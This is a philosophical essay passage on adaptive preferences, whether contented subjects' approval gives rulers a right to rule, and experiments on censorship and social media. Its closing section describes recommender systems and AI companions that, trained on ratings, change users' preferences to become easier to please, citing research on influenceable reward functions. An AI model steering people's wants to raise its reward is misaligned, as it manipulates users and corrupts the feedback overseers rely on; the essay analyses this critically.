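Bruckner is right that a preference formed covertly can later become legitimate. Good services could give Ana a sound reason for an opinion that began in the feed. But her belief that the services are good also needs checking. If she rated praise of the administration highly and complaints poorly, the feed would have shown her more praise. We would then have to ask whether that belief, too, could survive her learning how the feed had influenced it.

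The way she learned the facts would also affect the result. A companion that adjusts to her satisfaction might break the news so gently that she hardly reacted. An angry neighbour might provoke her into rejecting an opinion she would have reached without the feed. Independent auditors could do better by giving a random half of the city's users a plain record of what their feeds had left out, then comparing the two groups' opinions some weeks later. A large difference would suggest that many people's opinions had depended on not knowing what was in that record.

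A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. Benson's student would probably keep her standards of beauty after a full account of how she acquired them, and a citizen might keep her indifference to voting for the same reason. Colburn's test detects influences that work only while they are hidden, but the deepest influences may persist after they are revealed. Colburn could reply that he claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, and leaves open whether it requires anything more. To explain what is wrong in the student's case, though, he would have to say what else it requires.

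### Causes that nobody chose

Every preference, including one that passes all these tests, has causes that the person did not choose. People do not pick their parents or their first language, and the standards by which they judge their wants have unchosen causes too. Christman accepts that "no person is self-made". Galen Strawson concluded from a regress of this kind that free action is conceptually impossible. If that is right, it seems arbitrary to single out Ana's feed.

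Strawson's conclusion would not help the administration. If unchosen causes deprive every preference of its authority, Ana's approval cannot justify the closure, and her neighbours' wish to reopen the council has no authority either. Anyone who cites her approval has to hold that some preferences with unchosen causes are still people's own. Colburn excludes only preferences whose causes depend on concealment, so most unchosen causes do not disqualify a preference.

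Richard Pettigrew gives a better reply in his essay for the Blog of the APA, because it also covers influences whose effects could last after people discover them. He asks how much room and what resources an influence leaves people to make up their own minds. In one of his examples, a family punishes someone whenever she seeks anything for herself, until she sincerely prefers to give her things away. The punishment left her little room to decide. In another, novels, films and schools all teach that only a productive life has value, and someone who believes this agrees to dangerous surgery in order to keep working. This person was free to think, but the society withheld other ideas about what makes a life worthwhile. Pettigrew regards consent as less than fully effective in both examples. He contrasts them with Holt, who came to value parenthood by paying close attention to an actual child.

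Ana is more like the surgical patient than like Holt. Nobody threatened her, and she had plenty of time to think, but the case for an elected council gradually disappeared from what she read and from her conversations with her companion. Her situation is less clear than the patient's because Pettigrew's examples involve strong pressure from an unjust society, whereas her feed only followed her ratings. She could also have looked for other views, if any were available. A newspaper that attacked the closure, or a neighbour who argued with her about it, would have been another influence she did not choose, but it would have given her something to weigh against the feed.

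## Testing a preference by restoring the missing options

One way to test Ana's opinion is to tell her how her feed shaped it. Another is to reopen the council, make sure she knows it is open, and see whether she starts to want it again. Researchers could run this restoration test without reconstructing how she came to her opinion, and could also use it with Lena, who has no earlier opinion to compare with her present one.

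Elster suggested in his 1982 essay that freedom to do otherwise rules out adaptation. Suppose Ana wants to practise her music on Tuesday evening, and knows she is free to do that or to go to a council meeting instead. A lack of meetings cannot then explain why she wants to practise. The want may have other bad causes, such as manipulation, but it is not sour grapes. Elster concluded that, other things being equal, people's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things they want to do, are free to do and are free not to do. The options people have but don't want are therefore evidence about the wants they do have. This evidence is good only if they know about those options, because someone who wrongly thinks a door is locked may adapt as if it were.

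A closed option does not prove that a preference is adaptive. Ana's neighbour Marta had already turned against the council while it was open.

### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tried something close to a restoration test with university students in Beijing. China has filtered foreign websites since 2003, and the filter blocks many foreign news outlets. In November 2015 the two economists recruited 1,807 undergraduates, without telling them that the study involved censorship. They set aside 331 students who already used software to get round the filter, and assigned the other 1,476 at random to four groups:

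| | Free access for 18 months | No free access |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to read foreign news | 650 | 328 |
| Not encouraged | 313 | 185 |

The software normally cost $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign websites that the filter blocked. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by giving an answer that appeared on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

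Access alone changed little. In a 2018 draft, Chen and Yang reported that only 55 per cent of the students who received access without encouragement activated the software. Missed emails were probably not the reason, because 86 per cent of students who won a subscription to a video service in the same way activated it within a week. Fewer than 5 per cent of the software's active users regularly read foreign news sites. From these results alone, the researchers might have concluded that the students were free to read foreign news but did not want to.

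The newsletters made little difference either. After the quizzes began, encouraged students who had activated the software averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition, and the increase lasted after the payments stopped. Across all students with free access, including those who never activated the software, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week. That is little reading, though even paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes.

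At the end of the study, the students could buy the software for $4.50 a month. About 23 per cent of those who had received both access and encouragement bought it, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who had received no access. The share rises to 52 per cent if we include students who planned to buy a different tool. Some students wanted the tools for Google, social media and entertainment, so these figures overstate how many wanted the news.

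The students' political opinions changed too. In the final survey, which 1,372 students completed in April 2017, those with access and encouragement rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than the other groups did, and their satisfaction with its political performance 1.31 points lower. They were more likely to say that the political system needed fundamental change and that living in a democracy was important. They were no more likely to join protests or vote in local elections, but more of them planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, 13.5 percentage points above the other groups' 21.1 per cent.

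Fear does not seem to explain the students' earlier lack of interest. Before the experiment, 68.9 per cent said, when asked directly, that they did not completely trust the central government. The figure was 69.7 per cent with an indirect method that hid each person's answer, so few students were misreporting their views on this question. The researchers also kept the quiz payments small so that the money would be unlikely to overcome political fear.

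Chen and Yang think an important reason was that students underestimated foreign news. Nearly all of them knew about the censorship, but many thought a foreign report would add little to a Chinese one they had already read. Those who read the New York Times changed their minds. Many of the students had never read the paper and had no earlier desire for it to give up, so in this respect they resemble Lena more than the fox.

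The experiment does not show that censorship caused the lack of interest. Many people in countries with a free press ignore foreign news, and Chen and Yang accept that temporary encouragement might produce a lasting increase there too. They also cannot fully separate learning from habit, but habit alone would not explain why the encouraged students read so much more when there was important censored news. Their reading rose to more than double its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, and again when the president of Taiwan telephoned Donald Trump.

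Opening an option and telling people about it may not be enough for a restoration test. Many of the students wanted the option only after they had used it. If Ana's administration reopened the council, announced it once and found the public seats empty, that would be poor evidence that residents had rejected it.

### Does encouragement create the want?

Encouragement also influences people. If a government cannot cite contentment it produced as evidence, it may seem that researchers cannot cite a demand they produced by paying people.

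The 328 students who received encouragement without access help to answer this objection. They saw the same newsletters and quizzes but had no free way to open the blocked sites, and their beliefs about the media did not differ from those of students who received nothing. So the advertising and the impression that the researchers approved of foreign news did not change students' minds by themselves. The comparison is less informative about the effect of the money, because students who could not open the newspaper had less chance of earning it.

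The newspaper also influenced the students, and it did not make all their beliefs more accurate. Students with access and encouragement predicted that the Shanghai share index would end 2017 at about 3,046, while the others predicted about 3,363. It ended at 3,307, so the students who had read less foreign news were closer. The encouraged students were also too optimistic about economic growth in the United States. Chen and Yang say they cannot tell how much foreign media persuaded the students and how much it gave them objective information.

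We therefore cannot assume that the students' later distrust of the government was justified, but the experiment shows that some of their earlier trust depended on what they had not read. Students who had been more favourable to the government changed their views more, though they also had more room to become critical. If a government cited the students' original trust as endorsement, it would be relying on an opinion that a few minutes of reading a week could weaken.

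### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, took an option away instead of restoring one. In a randomised experiment, they had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The participants who deactivated spent less time online and more time on other things, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being improved, they knew less about the news, and they became less polarised politically. Afterwards they used Facebook much less and would have accepted less money than before to give it up.

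These users had always been free to take a month off, as Elster's criterion requires, but many of them may have had little idea what a month without Facebook was like. A preference can therefore meet his criterion and still change when people try the alternative.

The lower value they put on Facebook could itself be sour grapes. Their behaviour after the four weeks is better evidence of learning, because they chose to use Facebook less even when they could use it again. By Elster's reasoning about the farm labourer, if they had merely adapted to its absence, the effect should have worn off once it came back. But a broken habit could also explain why they used it less. It is also hard to say that the experience simply made them better informed, because they learned about life without Facebook but fell behind on the news.

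Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much users benefit from Facebook. Those measures rely on the payment people would accept to give it up, and that amount fell after people had tried doing without it. Similarly, an AI company that cites its users' reluctance to lose a product has weaker evidence of benefit if those users have not recently been without it.

### Options that nobody can restore alone

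Some options exist only if many people take them together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 US college students, some of whom used TikTok or Instagram. They asked how much money students would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks, and how much they would need, or would pay, to have every participating student at their university do it too. The students had a reason to answer carefully because the researchers could act on their answers. These are the averages for people who used each platform:

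| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stayed | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if the researchers had asked the others to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

Users wanted $55 to give up TikTok alone, yet would have paid $24 to be rid of it together. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by dropping the usual assumption that a product has no effect on people who do not use it. Let *X* be the share of other people who use the platform. Write *u*(1, *X*) for the value of using it and *u*(0, *X*) for the value of staying off it, and count a world in which nobody uses it as zero. TikTok is free, so the payment needed to leave alone measures

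*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) = 55

while the payment for everyone to leave measures

*u*(1, *X*) = −24.

So *u*(0, *X*) is −79. Compared with a world without TikTok, these users would lose an average of $79 over four weeks if they stayed off it while others used it, and they lose $24 by using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which someone is better off using the product than being the one person without it, but would be better off still if nobody had it. For Instagram, the same calculation gives a loss of $53 for staying off it and $6 for using it.

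These amounts are approximate. The students were pricing a shutdown they had not experienced, which would have covered only participants. The researchers said they would carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and on average the students put the chance of the Instagram shutdown at about 45 per cent.

*Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that when asked a simpler question, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The TikTok figure is far below the 60 per cent in the payment experiment, so estimates of the trap's size depend on how researchers measure it. Only 5 per cent of respondents wanted a world without navigation apps, which suggests that the students were not just expressing a general dislike of technology.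 Users who wanted a platform gone most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying (40 per cent for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram).

The trapped users do not have adaptive preferences, because they still prefer a campus without TikTok, even though none of them can bring it about alone. Baber describes Jayamma similarly, as someone who kept her job but would have preferred a better one that nobody offered her. If a researcher offered each student the chance to leave TikTok individually, most would refuse, and the researcher might mistake their refusal for endorsement of the platform.

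A council also requires other people to take part, so giving Ana alone a vote would not restore what she lost. She might reasonably decline to attend an empty chamber and still prefer a working council to the present administration.

### When the test changes the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. If your friends have become vampires and tell you it is wonderful, they are judging by a vampire's preferences, and you cannot find out whether you would agree without becoming one.

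A year of council work might change Ana in a similar way. If she ended it devoted to local politics, she might have discovered the council's value or become someone who enjoys committees. This makes it hard to decide how long a test should last. The Beijing students needed more than an announcement before their interest grew, but a long and absorbing trial could create a new want. A few minutes a week with a newspaper is unlikely to transform anyone in Paul's sense, so her argument is a stronger objection to long trials than to Chen and Yang's experiment.

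In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) applies the idea of transformative experience to adaptation. She argues that, on the most widely defended accounts of well-being, the same adaptive preference can be good for a person when judged from one point in time and bad when judged from another.

Some invented scores for Ana show how that is possible. Before the closure, she could have become someone who lives quietly with her companion and feed, which would score 7, or someone who campaigns to reopen the council and comes to love it, which would score 9. She became the quiet person, and a campaigner's life would now score only 4 for her. Her present preference therefore suits her, even though developing a different one would have been better. On Terlazzo's view, we can regret how Ana changed without thinking that she should now change back.

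This affects whether Ana's earlier, present or later opinion should count. Researchers who design AI systems face a formal version of the question when they decide whether a system should serve what its users wanted before, want now or will want later. When Ana had a council, she valued it, but she had never seen the administration at work. She has now seen it at work, but she formed her present opinion while the council was closed. If the council reopened, she would know both arrangements, but the reopening would have influenced her too.

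The answer depends on what we want to know. If Ana's doctor or daughter wants to know how to make her life go well this year, her present wants matter most. If the administration wants to use her opinion to justify the closure, her present approval is the weakest of the three, because the closure may have produced it. Her earlier objection avoids that problem, but she made it before she could know how well the services would run.

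The later Ana would have more experience, but we would need to check that she had not adapted again. Researchers could do this by comparing people who had moved in opposite directions. In the two invented towns, people gave 7 to their own arrangement and 4 to the other. Suppose the towns swapped arrangements for several years. If everyone again gave 7 to whatever they now had, we would learn no more from their later opinions than from their earlier ones. If people in both towns now preferred the council, including those who had just lost it, their experience of both arrangements might explain the agreement, since their present circumstances could not.

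### Reopening Ana's council

A fair test for Ana would have to restore a council that could make decisions, with votes for all residents. A forum that only advised the administration would not be the option she lost. She would also need to know that her stipend did not depend on her answer, or she might oppose the council out of caution. For her to hear much about the council, her feed and companion would have to stop filtering out news of it, or residents would have to switch them off during the trial.

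She would probably need some encouragement too, so the organisers could copy the Beijing experiment and pay a random group of residents a small sum to attend four meetings over four months. They could pay another group the same amount to attend four briefings by the administration's officials. If each group came to favour whatever it had attended, familiarity or the payment would be a likely explanation.

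The trial should then continue without payments for at least a year, long enough for the council to pass a budget and face an election. Early reactions would be unreliable. Laurin found that people rationalised a new situation within days, and a council closed for three years might also start badly because its members were out of practice. Repeatedly opening and closing it would not help, for the reason Elster gave against moving people to the countryside every second year.

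| Ana at the end of the trial | What it suggests about her survey answer |
|---|---|
| She attends meetings and wants the council to stay open | Her answer probably depended on the council's absence |
| She prefers music to meetings but wants the council to stay open | Her lack of interest in attending may be her own, but she no longer supports the closure |
| She has taken part and still wants the council closed | She may well endorse the closure |
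| She has never taken part and still wants the council closed | The trial has not tested her answer |

The test is better at supporting Ana's answer than at refuting it. If she takes part for a year and still wants the council closed, her opinion no longer depends on the council being absent. Habit could still explain it, so the organisers should ask for her reasons. If she wants to keep the council, she may only have grown used to having it back. The case against her survey answer would be stronger if she began to want the council as soon as the administration announced the trial, or if she were willing to give up something for it, as some of the Beijing students paid to keep their access.

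In the variant of Ana's case, she chose music over meetings while she could still go to them, so only her opinion that the council should stay closed needs this test. Lena could take the same test as her mother, but the council would be new to her, and a year might be too short to learn what it could do.

The organisers would need the consent of the people in power, who may not give it. At one of the two Beijing universities, Chen and Yang stopped recruiting early because of political pressure. Ana's administration could likewise forbid a trial, or reopen the council with too little money to do anything useful. If it refused a trial, it could not claim that Ana's approval had lasted after the council returned, though the refusal would not prove that she secretly wanted her vote.

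## From being content to approving of those who rule

Suppose the administration in Ana's city publishes a defence of its rule. It cites surveys in which most residents say they are happy, and concludes that it has a right to govern them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People who live under the arrangement are content.
2. Their contentment expresses a favourable judgement of the arrangement.
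3. That judgement is their own.
4. A favourable judgement of people's own helps to give their rulers a right to rule.

An anonymous survey can strongly support the first premise, but usually only for a majority. If 80 out of 100 residents are content, the administration still rules the other 20, and the happiness of the 80 can't count as theirs.

Suppose that 50 of the 80 contented residents think well of the administration's rule, and that 30 of those 50 hold an opinion that is their own. The administration would advertise the 80, but only the 30 would support its argument. A survey could find the first two figures, but to find the third, researchers would need to know how people formed their opinions.

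### Contentment without an opinion of the government

Ana's daughter Lena likes her job and her friends and has never thought about who runs the city, so her contentment is not a judgement of the officials. An elderly neighbour who loves his garden and his grandchildren also tells the pollster that life is good, yet he regards the officials as usurpers. Conversely, someone with a painful illness may be miserable and still think the administration governs very well.

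Pollsters deal with this by asking separate questions. The European Social Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, with the way the government is doing its job, and with the way democracy works in their country. In most of the countries it covers, people rate their lives well above their governments. But people who give a higher rating on one question tend to give higher ratings on the others, perhaps because good government improves lives or because cheerful people rate everything higher.

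Even the question about the government's job doesn't measure whether residents think the government should be in power. A resident may think the officials run the buses well but should never have been given the city to run. The sociologist Max Weber was interested in perceived legitimacy, people's belief that their rulers have the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that he traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of the system, and thought it made a social order more stable than self-interest or habit could. A resident who obeys only for the stipend lacks that belief, and might transfer her loyalty to anyone who paid more.

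Ana goes further than Lena, because she said in the survey both that life is good and that the council should stay closed. Her second answer is a judgement of the arrangement, so whether it counts as approval depends on whether the judgement is her own.

### Injustice in the history of a preference

Some tests of whether a judgement is a person's own depend on how she reflects, and others on what was hidden from her. Enoch's test is openly moral. He holds that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way, and that consent based on it may then lack some of its usual force.

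Enoch's main example is a woman in a community where wives go hungry so that their husbands can eat more than they need. She prefers this and identifies with the preference completely. Enoch thinks her wholeheartedness may show only how deep the oppression goes. For him, the problem is that the social order that shaped her preference violated her rights, not what she prefers. Another woman might go hungry out of love in a place where nobody expected it of her, and her choice could be fully her own.

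Enoch illustrates this by adapting the fable. If the grapes are too high, the fox's change of mind may be irrational, but it doesn't fail this test. If the fox was entitled to grapes within its reach, and Aesop took them away for the sake of his story, the fox's new preference is not autonomous.

An injustice in a preference's past is not enough, however. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with a piano and little else. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this love, but it seems as much his own as anyone's love of music. Enoch says the formation of a preference has to be sensitive to the injustice as an injustice, and admits he can't spell this out fully.

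That wording fits the robbed fox badly, because the fox might have adapted just as readily to grapes that nobody had stolen. A better version of the test may be whether the person has come to think little of what the injustice took from them. The fox has, and a captive who came to think freedom worthless would have, but the captive who loves the piano has not. If closing the council wronged Ana, her opinion that it should stay closed is suspect under this test, but a love of the cello that she developed on the evenings the closure left free would not be.

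Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous when the injustice behind it was more serious, or played a larger part in producing it relative to other causes. In his essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew similarly thinks it is wrong to accept a gift from someone whose family bullied her into selflessness, but perhaps less wrong than taking the thing without an offer. Enoch also suggests that if an injustice and something else would each have produced a preference alone, the preference may still be autonomous. So if three years of good services would have turned Ana against the council anyway, her opinion might still be autonomous despite the injustice of the closure. She might also make the opinion her own later, if she learns how it arose and still endorses it.

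*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) raises two objections. One concerns a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't end the persecution by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them, and would now choose it over succeeding alone. Oppression directly shaped this preference, but it still seems to be his own. The narrower version of Enoch's test can allow for this, because the man values the safety his society denied him no less than before. He has only come to value acting alone less, and nobody owed him that.

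Pettigrew's other objection is harder to answer. It concerns a system that gives people exactly the preferences it then satisfies. Whether the system is unjust depends partly on whether people get what they want, not counting wants that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether their wants are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the system is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter about either.

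We can avoid the circle in Ana's case because she wanted her vote when the administration closed the council. We can ask whether the closure wronged her without consulting any preference it later produced. Lena never wanted a vote, so a critic who says the closure wronged her needs an account of what citizens are owed that doesn't depend on what they want, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities. But a critic with such an account could object to the closure without discussing Lena's psychology. Enoch's test would add only that her approval can't excuse the closure.

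In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that people's satisfaction with their lives shows that their lives are going well when it is informed and autonomous. A missing fact makes satisfaction uninformed only if learning it would change how the person feels about her life. Sumner discusses a woman who was happy for years with a partner who was deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were a waste or that they were still good, and he thinks neither answer is required of her. To be autonomous, a person's satisfaction must not come from indoctrination or similar conditioning that lowered her standards. Sumner would accept what people report about their happiness unless a sceptic can give a reason to doubt that it meets these conditions.

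If Ana learned what her feed had done, she might change her mind about the council but still be satisfied with her life. In that case, her ignorance would be a reason to discount her opinion of the council but not her satisfaction. A critic could still question the standards she judges her life by, but would have to show that something had lowered them.

### Does approval give anyone a right to rule?

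Suppose that Ana's judgement is her own. The administration still needs to explain why her good opinion gives it any right over her.

In *Legitimacy without Liberalism* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Greene defends Weber's idea that a state is legitimate when its subjects believe it has a valid claim to power. She argues that this belief has moral weight because a state whose subjects hold it can keep the peace with little violence or intimidation. In her dissertation, *Legitimacy and democracy* (2014), she argues that a political order is legitimate to the degree that its subjects widely consent to it because of how well it governs.

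Greene's view, which she calls "quality assent", also sets a minimum standard for approval. As Enzo Rossi's *Review of Jack Knight & Melissa Schwartzberg, eds, NOMOS LXI* (2020) describes it, a regime is legitimate if enough of its subjects see some value in being ruled by it, and if their judgements are compatible with the regime providing basic security for everyone. A resident who supports the administration because he hopes it will let a gang drive out his foreign neighbours adds nothing to its legitimacy. Ana wishes nobody any harm, so her approval would count.

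This standard covers what people approve of but not how they came to approve of it. According to Rossi, Greene does not disqualify approval produced by manipulation or deception, because people can reach a correct conclusion by bad means. Rossi replies that a regime might conceivably brainwash its citizens into correctly accepting it, but he asks how likely that is and why anyone should take the risk.

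Rossi's reply is strong if approval matters as a sign that the regime deserves it. It is weaker against Greene's argument from peace, since a city whose residents were talked into contentment may need as few police as one whose residents reasoned their way to it. But Greene's argument may justify too much, because a sedative in the water supply would also keep the peace, and nobody would say that it gave the administration a right to rule. Greene could answer that sedated people are not judging anything, but that answer would not apply to a feed that produced the favourable judgements themselves.

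Greene's case for democracy may also count against the administration. She thinks democracies are legitimate because their institutions respond to popular approval and disapproval. Ana's administration measures approval but would stay in power no matter how much people disapproved.

In *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, Song also gives citizens' attitudes a large role, arguing that people who affirm their state in effect license it to use coercion against them, though affirming is different from consenting. But a state can win affirmation through propaganda. If affirmation won that way doesn't license coercion, the theory needs a test of how the affirmation came about.

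Other philosophers think the right to rule doesn't depend on contentment. Under Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out yourself. Ana has good reason not to poison her dinner guests. The city's officials have authority over her kitchen if their hygiene rules serve that purpose better than her own guesses, and whether she likes the officials makes no difference. The thesis could support the administration's authority over drains and food but not over other matters.

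John Simmons separates two questions that Raz's approach conflates: whether having a state is morally better than having none, and whether a particular state has a right to the obedience of particular people. Simmons thinks the second depends on those people's actual consent. If a stranger weeds your garden well every week without asking, you may be delighted, but he has acquired no right to come in or to send you a bill.

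Philip Pettit thinks the trouble with contented subjects is that someone else has power over them. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* compares theories that base legitimacy on a state's benefits, its merits and the will of its people. Pettit argues that only popular control over the state keeps individuals free from domination. Ana may be very happy with her officials, but she doesn't control them. John Rawls went further in one respect, holding in a passage van der Vossen quotes that nobody can acquire an obligation to an autocratic and arbitrary government, so even explicit consent to one would be void.

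David Hume objected long ago to theories of this kind, arguing that most states began in violence and that hardly anyone has had a real chance to consent to being ruled. If legitimacy requires actual consent, few governments have ever been legitimate, and many that most people would like to defend are not. Greene's approach is attractive partly because real governments can win and lose approval.

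### Endorsement and a good life

Defenders of popular rulers might appeal to Ronald Dworkin, who gave endorsement a central place in his account of a good life. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. He rejected the view that things can be valuable in her life whatever she thinks of them, and that her endorsement only adds to that value. On his account, a misanthrope who thinks other people's love worthless gains little from being loved by many people. Forcing an unbeliever to pray does not improve his life, even if prayer is valuable.

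It doesn't follow that whatever people endorse is good for them, or that every endorsement counts. Dworkin considered someone who comes to value prayer sincerely after being threatened with punishment. He thought the conversion could not justify the threat if the threat had damaged the person's ability to judge. A ruler who shapes people's opinions and then cites their endorsement would face the same objection.

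Dworkin's claim is also about what makes a person's own life go well, not about who may command others. Ana's endorsement of her quiet evenings may be part of what makes them good for her, but it doesn't settle what officials may do to the neighbour who thinks they are usurpers. Dworkin defended political obligation on different grounds, arguing that people have obligations as members of a political community. Someone could accept everything he says about endorsement and still think that a miserable citizen must obey a just law, or that a happy one owes nothing to a usurper.

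### The case for listening to contented people

Discounting contentment can do real damage. Where people have no vote, a satisfaction survey may be one of the few ways officials hear from them. Officials who come to believe that satisfaction means nothing may stop asking, or carry on with whatever they think best for people. Rulers can also use the same reasoning to dismiss complaints. If propaganda can make people contented, a minister can claim that agitators have misled every protester into discontent.

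Contented people usually know a great deal about their own lives, such as whether the clinic answers the telephone and whether the police are rude. Many of the critics will never have to live with the results of being wrong. The German data on poverty also suggest that adaptation is often incomplete. If bad treatment generally makes people unhappy, widespread happiness is a reason to think they are being treated well.

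All of this is compatible with giving contentment less weight when rulers have influenced it. We can illustrate how much less with invented figures. Suppose that 80 per cent of well-treated people say they are satisfied. A researcher starts out thinking that a resident is equally likely to be treated well or badly, then hears the resident's answer.

| | Little adaptation | Much adaptation |
|---|---|---|
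| Badly treated people who say they are satisfied | 40% | 70% |
| Chance that a satisfied resident is well treated | 67% | 53% |
| Chance that a dissatisfied resident is badly treated | 75% | 60% |

When people have adapted a great deal, their satisfaction is almost no evidence of good treatment, since it raises the probability that they are well treated only from 50 per cent to 53. Dissatisfaction still raises the probability that they are badly treated from 50 per cent to 60. A government that suspects its people have adapted therefore has more reason to heed complaints than praise. The minister who blames agitators would need evidence that they had made well-treated people complain, and the administration has far more influence than any agitator over what Ana reads.

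Enoch gives another reason not to dismiss people's answers. He distinguishes nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the last word on what concerns one. If injustice shaped a person's preference, that injustice damages her nonalienation, but overriding her choice still violates her sovereignty. He adds that it is often hard to tell whether injustice shaped a preference or the person sensibly chose the best of bad options. If the city held a referendum on the council, Ana's vote should count for as much as anyone else's, however she came by her opinion.

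### Evidence and authorisation

Approval can be evidence that rulers treat people well, or it can authorise those rulers to govern. Much of the disagreement about contented subjects comes from treating these two roles as one.

Suppose an investment manager moves a client's savings into a new fund without asking her. The fund does well and she is delighted. Her delight is some evidence that the fund was a good choice, though the accounts are better evidence. Her delight doesn't show that he had permission to move the money. If he explains what he did and offers to move the money back, and she tells him to leave it there, she authorises him to keep it in the fund from then on. She will have authorised this even if the fund later collapses.

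Anyone who knows the facts can give approval that serves as evidence of good treatment, including a visitor who has no right to decide anything. The more closely approval tracks good treatment, the stronger the evidence, though it is no longer important once better evidence is available. Authorisation must come from the people who will be subject to the power. They must be responding to a question about that power, and their refusal must make a difference.

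Ana's survey answer may be useful evidence about the city's services, but it probably doesn't count as authorisation, because nobody told her that the council would reopen if enough people asked for it. If her feed has made her praise unreliable, auditors can inspect the clinics and the accounts to find out how well the city is run, but even an excellent audit would not amount to her permission.

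If the administration claims that good results are enough to justify its power, as many unelected governments do, it can cite those results directly and needs the survey only as a rough check on them. If it accepts that residents have to authorise its power, a survey that changes nothing can't provide that authorisation. Greene's theory offers the administration more, because on that theory approval has value in itself. But if the administration rests its claim to power on approval, it has to accept that the claim weakens when approval falls.

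A binding referendum would come closer to authorisation, even after three years of personalised feeds, though on Enoch's view a vote shaped by injustice might not have full force. It would also raise the question of how long the result stays valid. Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign remained legitimate as long as it protected its subjects, even if they had first submitted to it under threat. John Locke made consent a test of a government's continuing performance as well as its founding. On his view, Ana's generation could not bind Lena's by voting once to keep the council closed. Lena would need a chance to give or refuse her own consent, and closing the council took away the ordinary means of doing so.

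## How AI systems come to shape what users approve of

Nobody told Ana's feed and companion to reduce her interest in politics. They adjusted to her satisfaction ratings, and over three years her interest faded. The same thing can happen with any system that developers tune to ratings, clicks or return visits:

1. The system shows people something, and the developers record how they respond.
2. A training procedure changes the system so that it does more of whatever led to good responses.
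3. What people see affects what they want, so some of the things they see make them easier to please later.
4. If training counts those later responses, it strengthens whatever made people easier to please, just as it strengthens good service.

A feed can raise its ratings by giving people what they already want or by changing what they want. The developers see higher ratings either way, and what people want can change without anyone intending it.

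### A feed that changes tastes

Suppose a user gives a feed a score out of ten in each of two periods. A neutral feed shows her things she already likes. A shaping feed shows her things she does not much like at first but has come to like by the second period.

| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral feed, as she rates it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shaping feed, as she rates it | 3 | 9 | 12 |
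| Shaping feed, judged by her original tastes | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A developer who compares the user's ratings will choose the shaping feed, which scores 12 to the neutral feed's 10. By her original tastes, the shaping feed is worth only half as much as the neutral one. The gap widens the longer she stays. Over ten periods, her ratings would add up to 84 for the shaping feed and 50 for the neutral one, but by her original tastes the shaping feed would be worth only 21.

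These figures don't show that the shaping feed harmed her. Piano lessons could produce the same figures if a pupil found the first pieces dull and later loved music she would once have switched off. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how a person's tastes changed and what she thinks of the change. The ratings don't record either.

Elster doubted that rulers could produce resignation by aiming at it, but a feed's developers can change what users want as a by-product of aiming only at ratings. He also denied that the benefit to rulers could explain why people become resigned, but training can link the benefit to the effect. If people who have lost interest in the council give higher ratings, training will tend to preserve whatever made them lose interest, so the benefit to the operator helps explain why the feed keeps having that effect.

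Not every taste that a feed creates is an adaptive preference. Someone who comes to love quiz shows through a feed, for example, has lost no options. But if a feed stops mentioning residents' meetings, the meetings can seem unavailable even though anyone may attend, and a person who stops wanting to go for that reason has formed an adaptive preference.

### Rewards that a system can influence

Researchers had already warned that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave the problem a general mathematical form.

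In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The usual theory assumes a single reward function, which gives each step a fixed value. Carroll and colleagues let the value depend on θ, the person's state of mind at the time, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ. A recommender system that maximises clicks then maximises roughly

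*R*(θ₁, step 1) + *R*(θ₂, step 2) + *R*(θ₃, step 3) + …

where θ₁ is the person's state of mind at the first step, θ₂ at the second, and so on. The system can increase this sum by choosing better steps or by changing θ.

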